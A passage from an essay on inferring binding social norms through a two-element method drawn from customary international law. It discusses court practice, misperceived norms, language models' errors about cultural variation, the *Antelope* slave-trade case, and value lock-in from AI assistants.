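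The two-element learner can tell these situations apart if it has records of how people respond. Suppose a town has an old ordinance against hanging out laundry on Sundays, and everybody ignores it, including the police. A researcher asks ten residents about their laundry. Nine say they have every right to hang it out, and one makes an excuse. With the first set of numbers from the ticket example, the odds are about 270 million to 1 against a binding rule. Ten conversations can't justify that much certainty, and the figure is so extreme largely because the calculation assumes the responses are independent, but they still clearly favor the conclusion that the rule isn't binding. Officials accused of taking bribes, in contrast, tend to deny it or call the money a gift, which is evidence that the rule against bribery is binding even if none of them ever goes to court.

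The Sunday ordinance is still the law, though, and a machine that ignores it is choosing which laws to follow. In discussing unjust laws, Kolt and colleagues warn that this kind of discretion could undermine the equal application of the law. They also think a machine that never resisted any law would create its own problems. A cautious design would obey a neglected statute when doing so causes little trouble, and refer the matter to a person when it causes a lot. For example, a household robot can wait until Monday to hang out the laundry, but if its owner needs a clean uniform by Sunday night, it can mention the ordinance and let the owner decide.

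## When is evidence of what people hold binding misleading?

The two-element learner infers what people hold binding from their complaints, excuses and claims of right. International lawyers have relied on similar evidence for about a century, and their critics have found many ways it can mislead. Most of these criticisms also apply to surveys, the ratings developers collect, and language models that learn from what people write.

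### Who felt bound first?

The first state to rely on a new custom must be mistaken or bluffing, because the rule doesn't exist yet. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a nineteenth-century German jurist, pointed out that if the first act doesn't count because it rests on an error, the second act becomes the first and fails for the same reason, as does every later one.

Bradley (2014), in *A State Preferences Account of Customary International Law Adjudication*, reviews the main explanations of how a new customary rule begins. The most common is that the first states to follow it were mistaken about the law. Bradley objects that many governments would have to make the same mistake at once, even though many have good legal advice. If only the badly advised ones made it, they would be leading the development of the law. Another explanation is that a few states assert a rule they know doesn't exist,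 and the rest go along with it. If the rest believe the assertion, they are making the same mistake. If they give in to pressure, as weaker states might have done when Britain had the strongest navy, they act from fear rather than a sense of duty. Other lawyers think a usage gradually becomes law, but they don't explain what causes the change.

Savigny answered that custom only reveals a rule that already exists in the shared spirit of a people, so the first state to act on the rule can be right that it is binding. Few lawyers now believe in such a spirit. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, weakened the requirement so that states must believe some norm requires the practice, but not necessarily a legal one. Bradley would have judges ask which norms the relevant states want to be bound by from now on. This resembles Lepard's definition of *opinio juris* and likewise makes law harder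 to tell from states' wishes.

Kelsen's answer works well for everyday norms. The first people who lined up at a bus stop may have thought it unfair to push past someone who had waited longer, which didn't require believing in a rule about lines. The mistake theory also looks more plausible for everyday norms than for norms between states, since agents in Oldenburg and Tan's simulated village came to share norms through this kind of mistake.

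Many lawyers don't try to solve the puzzle of how a rule begins. The International Law Commission's rapporteur wrote that the "theoretical torment" over *opinio juris* has rarely stopped anyone from using it. That is a fair reply from someone who needs to know whether a rule exists today, not how it began. A learner can also set the puzzle aside, provided its records have dates. Suppose diners hardly ever objected to smoking in restaurants in 1970 and nearly always did by 2010. A learner that pooled the forty years would infer a weak norm, which might not describe either year.

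Cho describes a similar circular problem in identifying custom. To recognize that states are complying with a rule, observers must know that states believe in it, but to find that belief they must already know which conduct counts as compliance. The learner avoids this by writing down a candidate rule before testing it. However, using the learner could create a new circular problem. If a million cars stop fully because their software inferred a rule, the next recordings will contain far more full stops, and the rule will seem better supported. Engineers would have to keep the machines' own conduct out of the evidence.

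### Interests that look like duties

In April 1898, during the Spanish-American War, an American admiral ordered the capture of two Spanish fishing boats, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*, off Cuba. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1900 that the capture was unlawful. As Cho recounts, the Court traced a custom of sparing such boats back to the time of Henry IV of England.

In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner attributed customs such as sparing fishing boats in wartime to self-interest, not a sense of duty. They argued that navies usually spared the boats because they were worth little and warships were more useful elsewhere. When seizing the boats served a military purpose, navies tended to seize them.

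Goldsmith and Posner used game theory to generalize the argument. Sometimes states behave alike because each is following its own interest, whatever the other does. Sometimes a strong state coerces a weak one. Two states may also hold back because each expects the other to retaliate, or they may coordinate on the same conduct because both lose if they differ. Goldsmith and Posner doubted that mutual restraint could hold among many states, because cheating becomes harder to detect and punish. None of these situations requires a state to feel legally bound, so lawyers who infer a duty from the pattern are going beyond the evidence.

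Recordings of people contain all these situations too. Drivers keep to one side of the road partly because they would otherwise hit oncoming traffic. Employees laugh at their manager's jokes because the manager sets their pay. Both patterns may be nearly universal, but employees may have no duty to laugh.

Andrew Guzman, another legal scholar, replied that breaking a rule damages a state's reputation, so other governments trust that state less and ask for more in the next negotiation. A state that complies to avoid this is acting in its own interest, but the interest exists only because other governments hold the rule binding. Bradley contrasts Guzman's conclusion that custom can affect behavior with a later book in which Goldsmith and Posner deny that custom has any independent influence.

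Hart's view that people can accept a rule out of long-term self-interest provides a further reply. A shopkeeper who is honest because honesty is good for business may still criticize dishonest competitors and admit fault when caught. So an interest in complying doesn't disprove a duty, but it makes compliance almost useless as evidence of one. Goldsmith and Posner's argument therefore works best against anyone who infers acceptance from practice alone, which the Commission also forbids. It is weaker against an inquiry that looks at protests and excuses, unless those are self-interested as well.

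### How courts establish custom

Whether a custom exists can decide whether a criminal conviction stands. Scoville (2023) describes a case in which defendants were convicted of drug trafficking under a law that relied on Congress's power to punish offenses against the law of nations. An American court threw out the convictions after the defendants argued successfully that custom doesn't prohibit drug trafficking.

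Courts rarely seem to examine both elements before they answer such questions. Stefan Talmon (2015) found that in most cases the International Court of Justice simply asserted the rules it applied. In an abstract, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati call the textbook test "difficult (maybe impossible) to apply" (International Law Reporter, *Choi & Gulati*, 2015). In the published chapter (2016), they conclude that international judges ignore the two-part definition.

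Petersen (2016) gives the most detailed figures in *The International Court of Justice and the Judicial Politics*, based on 48 decisions from 1949 to 2015. In these decisions, the Court found 95 customary rules, often for more than one reason.

| What the Court relied on | Number of rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaties** | 45 | 47.4% |
| **Consent of the parties to the case** | 29 | 30.5% |
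| **Earlier decisions** | 17 | 17.9% |
| **Resolutions of international institutions** | 15 | 15.8% |
| **A general reference to state practice** | 12 | 12.6% |
| **Assertion** | 10 | 10.5% |
| **What would work well** | 6 | 6.3% |
| **Fairness** | 3 | 3.2% |

In none of the 95 findings did the Court rely on a detailed analysis of what individual states had done.

Petersen's 10.5 percent and Talmon's majority seem to conflict, probably because they measure different things. Petersen treats a reference to a treaty as a reason, while a stricter reader might say that a judge who only cites a treaty has examined neither practice nor belief. Petersen also counts each rule only the first time it appears. The Court treated the same rule about interpreting treaties as customary in sixteen decisions between 1991 and 2015, and Petersen includes only the first.

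Petersen thinks the Court avoids relying on state practice to protect its authority. It can't enforce its judgments, and states can withdraw from its jurisdiction, as France did after the nuclear tests cases in the 1970s and the United States did after a preliminary ruling in the Nicaragua case. If a judge cites the practice of twelve states, people can ask why the judge chose those twelve. A treaty that most states have joined or a rule that both parties accept looks neutral. EJIL:Talk!'s *Induction, Assertion and the Limits of the Existing Methodologies* suggests that the method itself may be partly to blame.

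Omri Sender and Michael Wood replied to Talmon that assertion is a way of writing a judgment, not a method of finding law. Judges may have examined the evidence and left it out, especially for rules that nobody disputes. Petersen makes the opposite inference, that judges who had derived a rule by legal reasoning would have disclosed the reasoning. Either way, readers can't check evidence that the judges don't give.

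The figures also cover only the rules the Court accepted. The Court looks more closely at practice when it rejects a rule, perhaps because a few contrary examples are enough to reject one. The *Lotus*, *Asylum* and *North Sea* judgments fit this pattern. Students who learn the method from those cases may get too favorable an impression of how courts use it.

Training data can have the same weakness. When a rater labels an act "wrong", the dataset rarely records how the rater reached that conclusion. A program that learned from judgments, as Boeglin suggests, would also learn rules that judges had merely asserted. An asserted rule may still be correct, so developers shouldn't discard such labels. They could ask raters for an example of someone objecting to the act, and give less weight to a label when nobody can think of one. They should also be careful with agreement between a few people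 who have a stake in the outcome. If two drivers who have collided agree on who had to give way, that may settle their dispute, but it is weak evidence of what the rest of the town accepts.

### Statements that cost little

Governments can condemn an abuse at the United Nations while their own police commit it. How much this matters depends on whether a lawyer starts from conduct or from statements, two approaches that Anthea Roberts distinguishes in *Traditional and Modern Approaches to Customary International Law* (2001). In the traditional approach, lawyers infer a rule from many instances of conduct. Such rules form slowly and describe fairly accurately what states do. In the modern approach, lawyers derive particular duties from a general statement, such as a treaty or a General Assembly declaration. These rules can form quickly and are often morally attractive, but they may describe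 what states wish they did.

The sliding scale mentioned earlier comes from Frederic Kirgis's *Custom on a Sliding Scale* (1987). At one end, a very frequent and consistent practice needs little or no separate proof that states feel bound. At the other, a very clear belief that a rule is binding can establish it with little or no supporting practice. Kirgis added that lawyers should accept either one in place of the other more readily for a ban on aggression or serious human rights abuses than for a rule about something harmless.

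According to Petersen, Tasioulas goes further and would allow a morally important rule to arise "even in the teeth of considerable countervailing practice". The danger is that lawyers will find the rules they already want. Petersen quotes Martti Koskenniemi's complaint about a book on human rights and custom, whose author seemed to have firm views on which norms were binding and used whatever arguments were available to support them.

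Roberts tries to avoid this in two steps. Lawyers first work out which possible rules fit both the practice and the statements reasonably well, then choose the one that makes the best moral sense. They go back and forth between the steps until the results agree. This keeps lawyers from ignoring practice completely, but those with different moral views can still find different rules in the same evidence.

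The two-element learner also lets strong evidence of one element make up for weak evidence of the other, but it shouldn't copy Kirgis's special treatment of serious wrongs. Torture is terrible, which is a good reason to act on weak proof of a ban, but it doesn't make the proof stronger. The learner already accounts for the stakes when it sets its threshold for obeying, so they shouldn't also affect its estimate of whether the rule exists.

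Anyone learning norms from behavior has to allow for statements that take little effort to make. Almost everyone would tell a survey that people ought to wash their hands after using the toilet. Suppose sensors in a public restroom show that 60 percent of people wash when they are alone and 90 percent when someone else is at the sink. The 30-point difference is better evidence of a norm than the survey, because people took some trouble to avoid being seen leaving without washing. But it may show only that people expect disapproval, not that anyone would actually disapprove.

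### When people misjudge one another

People can be wrong about what others accept. In what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others support it. They keep complying and say nothing, and each takes the others' silence as support.

Governments may do this too. A foreign ministry that doubts a rule might endorse it in public because it assumes everyone else believes in it, and lawyers would count the endorsement as *opinio juris*. Bradley quotes Jonathan Charney's complaint that the International Court of Justice rarely looks into states' "unpublicized opposition", though the Court would have little way of finding it.

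In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives took jobs. They brought 500 men aged 18 to 35 to sessions in Riyadh, each with about 30 men from the same part of the city. Each man stated privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many others in the room agreed, and could earn money for an accurate guess.

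In total, 87 percent agreed, but the average guess was 63 percent, and nearly three quarters of the men guessed too low. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 23 percent of the men who hadn't heard the true figure and 32 percent of those who had.

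The team called the men again three to five months later. In the uninformed group, about 6 percent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 16 percent in the informed group. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was about 1 percent in the uninformed group and 6 percent in the informed group. Employment was also higher in the informed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

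The men might have told the researchers what they thought educated outsiders wanted to hear. The researchers tested for this with a method that hides each person's answer among several others, and they found similar support. Giving up the gift card is also evidence of sincerity, because a man who only pretended to agree had no reason to do it.

Most of the men rejected the idea that women shouldn't work. A learner that watched these households and listened to what men said in public would probably still have found a norm against women working. The two kinds of evidence would have agreed, and a lawyer might have considered them strong evidence of a norm.

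The men's mistake was milder than the usual definition of pluralistic ignorance suggests. On average, they realized that most other men approved of wives working, but they thought 37 percent disapproved when only 13 percent did. Correcting that estimate changed what some of them did. The learner therefore needs to record what people do, what they privately think, and what they think others think. If private opinion and beliefs about it differ as much as they did in Riyadh, people may start to behave differently as soon as they learn what others think. A chatbot that told a husband that most of his neighbors disapproved of working wives would make the mistake worse.

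People may also misjudge how others will react to a breach. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 everyday violations from Reddit and asked 871 people what onlookers would do and what they should do. The team suggests that a gap between the two answers can help detect pluralistic ignorance about enforcement. They found such a gap for gossip, which people expected but didn't approve of.

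Participants considered 73 percent of the situations morally wrong, yet they often expected onlookers to do nothing. Doing nothing made up 22 percent of answers about close friends and family, 38 percent about acquaintances and 60 percent about strangers. So a stranger's silence is poor evidence of approval.

Six language models predicted more punishment than people did. Some overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent. When the question changed from what onlookers would do to what they should do, the models shifted from gossip toward confronting the offender, while people still favored restraint. A developer who used a model to simulate a town's reactions instead of observing them would therefore see too many reprimands and might infer rules that nobody enforces.

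### How common conduct affects judgment

Lawyers separate practice from acceptance partly so that they can check each against the other. But acceptance partly depends on practice, because a government that sees many others do something may come to regard it as lawful. Lawyers don't treat this as an error, since custom changes this way.

People's moral judgments shift toward what they believe is common. In *Bidirectional Associations Between Descriptive and Injunctive Norms* (2015), Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and Julie Coultas found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". Learning that a behavior was common led participants to infer that others approved of it, and also influenced their own moral judgments. When recalling what they had learned, participants even confused information about what was common with information about what was moral.

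Björn Lindström and colleagues ran nine experiments for *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (2018). Participants watched others behave generously or selfishly, and the researchers varied how many people did each. Participants judged generous behavior, and even selfish behavior, to be more moral and less deserving of punishment when it was common. In a town where nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, people will probably judge rolling less harshly than in a town where it is rare, even if both towns hold the same rule.

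Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a learner asks ten people whether it is wrong to roll through a stop sign, and six say yes. The learner has calibrated its estimates on rare violations, which 90 percent of people call wrong if there is a rule and 40 percent if there isn't. It calculates

(0.9 / 0.4)⁶ × (0.1 / 0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.1,

so the answers count 10 to 1 against a rule. But suppose that for common violations the correct figures are 60 percent and 20 percent. Then

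(0.6 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.8)⁴ ≈ 46,

and the same ten answers count 46 to 1 in favor.

The learner therefore needs separate estimates for common and rare conduct. Researchers could also describe an unfamiliar town, tell some participants that most drivers there stop and others that most roll through, and compare the answers. If disapproval hardly differs between the groups, the described practice has had little effect on the testimony.

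Correcting for people's leniency toward common acts can go too far. Some people who judge a common act leniently have changed their minds, and if enough do so, the rule is disappearing. A learner that always adjusted their answers to what people would say if the act were rare could keep enforcing a rule the community had dropped. People's responses to actual breaches may help show whether they still hold the rule, since someone who has really given it up should stop making excuses for breaches.

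### Whose evidence gets recorded

There are more than 190 states, and lawyers seldom have evidence of what most of them hold binding. Bradley considers the International Court of Justice's judgment in the dispute between Germany and Italy over immunity unusually thorough, yet the court looked at legislation from ten states and court decisions from about a dozen. Some countries publish little in languages that foreign lawyers read, and many more have never faced the question. Lawyers therefore end up using evidence from states with large diplomatic services and well-indexed courts to represent the rest.

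National judges make the imbalance worse when they learn about custom from books. Lawfare's *How Do American Courts (and Scholars) Ascertain Customary International Law?* reports that 62 percent of the authors whom US federal courts cited on the subject were American, 12 percent were British, 4 percent were German, and 3 percent each were Swiss and Italian. A rule that looks universal in this literature may mostly reflect what English-speaking scholars have noticed.

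The Commission's answer is to require representative practice and to look especially at the states a rule affects. That is sound, but lawyers can't follow it where records don't exist. They can at least decide which states to examine before they see the evidence, and then report the states for which they found none.

Developers of a norm learner might hope that a language model could fill such gaps, since it was trained on text from all over the world. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 behaviors, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, and participants rated how appropriate each of the 150 combinations was from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude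 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating in each society.

All four models made societies look too similar, predicting differences 43 to 49 percent as large as the real ones. They were also bad at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behavior. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

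Doubling the predicted differences to fix the first problem would make the predictions less accurate. The best linear correction multiplies each predicted difference by the correlation divided by the relative size of the predictions. For GPT-5 this is 0.27 / 0.49, or about 0.55, and for the other models it is about 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are rough because they use averages over many scenarios, but they suggest that an engineer should shrink the differences further, since the models so often assign them to the wrong societies.

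Prompting in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a good test because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. No model recovered the difference between the two countries in English or Arabic. The models' errors were smaller for richer and more developed societies. Most of this difference in error disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's ratings were and how widely they varied, so it may not come from better knowledge of rich countries.

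The models were much more accurate on behavior that people find vulgar, such as kissing and flirting in the wrong place. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about such differences. Accuracy had no clear relation to how often people called a behavior inconsiderate. This is a problem for learning duties, because being inconsiderate usually means letting another person down, while vulgarity may violate no one's rights.

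About 70 percent of the survey's participants were students, and the participants' average age was 28, so the survey provides little evidence of what older people hold binding. Still, asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its predictions, which suggests that the student sample doesn't explain the errors. The survey also asked about appropriateness, which is a looser idea than obligation. It would have to ask about duties separately to test whether the models predict those any better.

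When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when these answers were compared with the real survey ratings, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. A developer who asks a model what "people" find acceptable is therefore likely to get its prediction for Americans, which may not match what Americans think. The developer would learn more about what people in Algiers hold binding by collecting a few hundred complaints and excuses there.

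## What if a wrong is itself held binding?

A learner that gets past all these difficulties knows exactly what a community does and what it holds binding. But it has still learned only the community's own standard, which may be terrible. For centuries, European governments let their subjects buy and sell Africans and regarded the trade as lawful. A learner watching those governments would have found a general practice and a widely accepted right to engage in it, and no reason to call the traders wrongdoers.

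### The *Antelope*

In March 1820, privateers off the coast of Africa captured a Spanish slave ship, the *Antelope*, after taking captives from several other vessels. A US Treasury ship later seized the *Antelope* near Florida with roughly 280 Africans on board. Spanish and Portuguese officials claimed most of the Africans as property, while the United States, acting as the Africans' guardian, asked for their freedom.

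In the Supreme Court's 1825 decision in *The Antelope*, Chief Justice Marshall wrote that hardly anyone would deny that the slave trade violated the law of nature, because people have a natural right to the fruits of their own labor. But he wrote that a judge had to go by usage, the acts of nations, and general assent. Every nation with distant colonies had authorized the trade, claimed a right to it, and allowed others the same right. The trade had gone on for nearly two centuries "without opposition, and without censure". Marshall concluded that international law permitted it.

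Marshall's reasoning is close to the two-element method, and his conclusion is hard to fault on the evidence he counted. But he counted only the assent of the part of the world to which a judge belongs, which left out the captives in the ships. The two-element learner has the same weakness, because someone has to specify whose acceptance counts before it starts. If it had counted the captives, it would not have found general acceptance. But engineers in 1750 would have come from the same society as the traders, and might never have thought of including the captives.

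### How the law changed

Britain and the United States both passed laws against the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then pressed other countries to ban it by treaty. Judges disagreed about what this meant for international law. In 1822, three years before Marshall's decision, Justice Joseph Story ruled in another case that the trade violated the law of nations, relying partly on moral principle and partly on European treaties and declarations.

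*International Norms and Politics in the Marshall Court's Slave Trade Cases* points out that the outcomes didn't match the judges' theories. Story gave the slave ship in his case to the French king, although his theory called for confiscating it. Marshall cut the number of Africans going to Spain from 166 to 93 and refused Portugal's claim to 130 others because no Portuguese owner had come forward in five years. The people he kept from Spain and Portugal eventually went free and traveled to Liberia. A learner that saw only what happened to the ships and captives might have guessed wrong about which judge considered the trade lawful.

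Marshall also noticed that governments that still tolerated the trade now almost disavowed it, and quietly allowed it rather than legalizing it. Under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, this change matters because these governments were no longer openly claiming a right. But Marshall held that a right all nations had by common consent could end only for those that gave it up, so any government could keep the trade lawful for its own subjects. National laws and treaties, including the Slavery Convention of 1926, did more to change the rule than breaches of it did. ELDH's *Transatlantic Slave Trade one of the Gravest Crimes Against Humanity*, a statement by a European lawyers' association, notes that the ban is now a peremptory norm.

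Governments still argue about what follows from the slave trade having once been lawful. In March 2026, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026) called the trade the gravest crime against humanity, by 123 votes to 3 with 52 abstentions. The United States voted against the declaration, arguing that there is no legal right to reparations for acts that international law did not prohibit at the time. Britain abstained, citing the principle that an act should be judged by the law of its day. allAfrica's *Present but Displaced* (2026) replies that this principle may protect a state from liability for centuries-old acts, but doesn't settle what institutions owe for wealth and cultural property they still hold. Nobody in this dispute defends slavery, and governments can agree that the trade was lawful and still call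 it abhorrent, as Britain's representative did.

### Is and ought

A judge can report that a practice is both lawful and wrong, but a machine also has to decide whether to take part in it. "People hold X binding" does not entail "X is right", and the same goes for what people hold permitted. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, base their argument on a version of this gap in which no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. One of their examples of a descriptive statement is "Many people find deception to be unethical". The two-element learner's findings are all descriptive in the same way, however good its evidence.

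A developer could close the gap by adding a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise. They object that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would do harm, and that people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. The two-element learner can avoid copying the cheating by classifying it as a breach. But it would not classify a wrong as a breach if the community approved of it, so in 1750 it would have helped a merchant buy captives.

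Kim and colleagues call an approach mimetic if it imitates human activity that bears on values, and anchored if it ties the machine's behavior to intrinsic values such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except in well-known cases such as lying to a would-be murderer. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

Their definition of mimetic includes learning from surveys and from what people say about values, so the two-element learner is mimetic too. Imitating people's standards instead of their conduct is a big improvement, but the learner still adopts whatever standards people happen to have.

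One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded New York street it would learn to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". They classify the actual wheelchair as hybrid because its designers had it learn from people who behaved well. That classification seems generous, since the designers made the moral judgment and the wheelchair could not have repeated it elsewhere. A two-element learner might do better in New York because pedestrians complain when someone shoves them, though a little jostling might be fine if they didn't mind it.

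### Could everyone act on the same reasons?

Kim and colleagues propose that a properly anchored system should test the reasons for an action. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. The theft passes the test only if the thief can rationally believe that these reasons could still hold if everyone who had them did the same. The thief can't believe this, because shops would then lock up their watches and nobody would get away with stealing one. The theft therefore fails the test, however many people approve of it.

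What people accept can still matter as a fact. In some places, drivers consider it wrong to push into traffic from a side street without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. Where it is expected, a driver can include "people here accept it" among the reasons for pushing in, and the plan passes because everyone already drives this way and traffic keeps moving. The two-element learner could supply this kind of fact to an anchored system, which would then decide what to do with it.

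But the same reasoning seems to permit the slave trade. A merchant's reasons might have been that captives were for sale, that buying them was profitable and that the merchant's society accepted the trade. Merchants acted on those reasons for generations, and the trade continued. Kim and colleagues have two further principles, one about maximizing welfare and one about autonomy. The second forbids interfering with other agents' ethical plans without their informed or implied consent. It clearly rules out the trade, provided the machine treats the captives as agents. The law of the time treated them as property, so someone would have had to decide who counts as an agent before applying the principle.

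### Assuming a moral framework

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no amount of data on what people do can establish what they ought to do. A person who chooses one option over another may be expressing a deep conviction, following the crowd, misunderstanding the question or trying to influence the machine, and the recorded choice is the same in each case.

This problem is partly empirical and partly moral. Researchers can learn more about people's motives, but even perfect knowledge of those motives would not show whether their choices were right.

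Spizzirri argues that assuming a moral framework and using data only to fill in the details does not close the gap, because the assumption is already a moral commitment. Assistance games, for example, assume that a person has a utility function, which the machine then estimates. Spizzirri also thinks this assumption is false, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

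Spizzirri is right that the gap moves, but moving it is useful. Any moral argument has to start from a moral premise, and a premise that developers have written down is easier to criticize than one hidden in their choice of data. A framework also needn't put every value on one scale and could instead consist of a few prohibitions, although Spizzirri points out that written principles conflict too, and someone still has to choose between them.

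The two-element learner already assumes that a machine should generally respect what the community holds binding. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives some reasons to accept this premise. Shared moral beliefs help people cooperate, and a machine that followed them would refuse many malicious requests. But Gabriel warns that people can be mistaken in what they believe as well as in what they do. The premise therefore needs exceptions, and there are several proposals for who should make them.

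### Moral judgment in finding the rule

Tasioulas asks for moral judgment from whoever identifies a custom, and also makes it part of *opinio juris* itself. In this account, a state counts as accepting a rule only if it judges that the rule is morally justified, or would be if it became law. Wanting the rule isn't enough, because a powerful state may want one that it wouldn't defend as fair.

By 1825, this might have counted against the slave trade, since governments that almost disavowed it presumably doubted its morality. In 1750, the result would have depended on whether governments sincerely believed their justifications for it. Tasioulas accepts that such judgments can be wrong and that self-interest often distorts them.

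The decision belongs partly to states and partly to whoever interprets their practice. Story's moral reasoning led him to a better view of the slave trade than Marshall's, but a judge who believed in slavery could have used moral reasoning just as freely to defend it. A machine should evaluate a rule separately from estimating whether people accept it, and the stakes shouldn't affect that estimate either.

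### Rules without exceptions, and objectors

In international law, the bans on slavery, torture and genocide are peremptory, so states can't set them aside even by treaty. A machine could have a similar list of bans and refuse to help with slavery even in a community that approved of it.

However, a rule becomes peremptory only when a very large majority of states accept it. A ban on slavery would not have qualified in 1750. Peremptory rules are effective at stopping a community from returning to a wrong it has rejected, but they can't reveal one that nearly everyone still accepts. A mistaken peremptory rule would also be very hard to remove.

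A persistent objector, in contrast, decides for itself. A government that had opposed a supposed right to trade in slaves from the beginning could have refused to be bound by it. But a government can also use the exemption to keep doing wrong. South Africa's government rejected the emerging ban on apartheid for decades. Lawyers now generally deny that the exemption applies to peremptory rules, which prohibit the worst wrongs. Captives could not have used the exemption, since only states can be persistent objectors.

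A machine could apply the idea to its owner in a limited way. If a family has always ignored the local custom of dressing formally for dinner, its household robot needn't remind them of it. The family's objection should carry much less weight when a norm protects other people.

### Human rights as a floor

Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for alignment because people can support them for different reasons. Some believe human life is sacred, while others see rights as part of a contract with the state or as a proven way to reduce harm, so developers needn't decide which moral theory is true. Gabriel also argues that machines may need constraints against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. Slavery is an easy case because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has prohibited it since 1948.

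Governments adopted the Declaration, but AI developers would have to decide how it applies to a machine, and its wording allows many interpretations. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance on what a machine should actively do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat people, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

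*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a small experiment at Google. Two language models assessed 100 simulated failures by AI agents, using either criteria based on the Declaration or a list of risks compiled from government and corporate policies. In one case, an agent overlooked a Japanese manual and wrongly concluded that a new surgical suture could be patented. The feedback based on the list of risks recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. The feedback based on the human rights criteria warned that a patent could make the suture less affordable and suggested considering humanitarian licensing.

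The human rights criteria drew attention to people outside the conversation, like those Marshall's inquiry left out. But the agent's actual mistake was not searching Japanese sources carefully enough, and neither set of feedback, as described, corrected it. The experiment also tested how models assess failures, not whether training on such assessments improves behavior. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues say developers still need a way to handle conflicts between rights, and that human rights experts and civil society should help write the rules for AI models.

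### What people would endorse on reflection

A machine could instead follow what people would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel thinks this would avoid many errors but wouldn't rule out harmful aims. Hume held that reason and full information are compatible with any goal, and a slave trader who knew all the facts might still have wanted the money.

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a more demanding test, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Anyone who might turn out to be a captive would be unlikely to accept the slave trade, so the trade could have failed this test in 1750 even if every government in Europe approved of it. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off.

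Nobody can observe such a choice, so whoever runs the thought experiment largely decides the result. A planter running it might have left Africans out. A language model asked what people would think after reflection might repeat common opinions from its training data. Researchers could get some evidence by giving people relevant facts, letting them hear from those a practice affects, and recording which judgments they keep. This could also correct people's mistaken beliefs about what others think, as happened in Riyadh.

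Of these proposals, human rights are probably the most practical starting point for a machine, because people have already written them down and spent decades arguing about what they mean. The learner could follow local norms that don't violate basic rights, and developers could use reflection to find gaps in the list of rights.

### Fixing today's norms in place

A machine that accurately learned what people accepted in 1750 could have made the slave trade harder to abolish. If millions of people had relied on it for advice, they would have kept hearing that the trade was normal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this risk and calls it value lock-in.

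The simulation uses points in a space to represent a person's values, an assistant's model of those values, and the values best suited to current conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its model toward the person's current values at a rate λ. The person moves toward the best-suited values at a rate *w*, but the assistant pulls them back toward its older model of their values with strength α. The full simulation also includes random changes and the influence of friends, and by default has 1,000 people, each with an assistant.

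Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it really measures how much the assistant influences the person. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a single person with an assistant ends up behind by

*v* × (α + λ) / (λ*w*).

They also consider institutions that follow public opinion, so that people who change slowly also slow changes in the conditions around them. The table uses their formulas with the default rates λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, and assumes institutions respond to opinion at a rate of 0.05.

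| Assistant's pull (α) | How far the person lags behind steady change | Speed of change if institutions follow opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 steps | 1/2 of the original speed |
| **0.1** | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| **0.5** | 120 steps | 1/7 |

An assistant that updates faster does less harm. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 steps to 40.

The team also simulated a sudden, large change in conditions. People with a weak pull from their assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (0.5) remained badly adapted. They kept using their assistants because the assistants still matched their outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues describe these people as trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the change. With the default rates, their equations for a single person imply that people under the strong pull would still recover, but slowly,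 with the remaining gap eventually halving about every 90 steps, compared with about every 30 under the weak pull.

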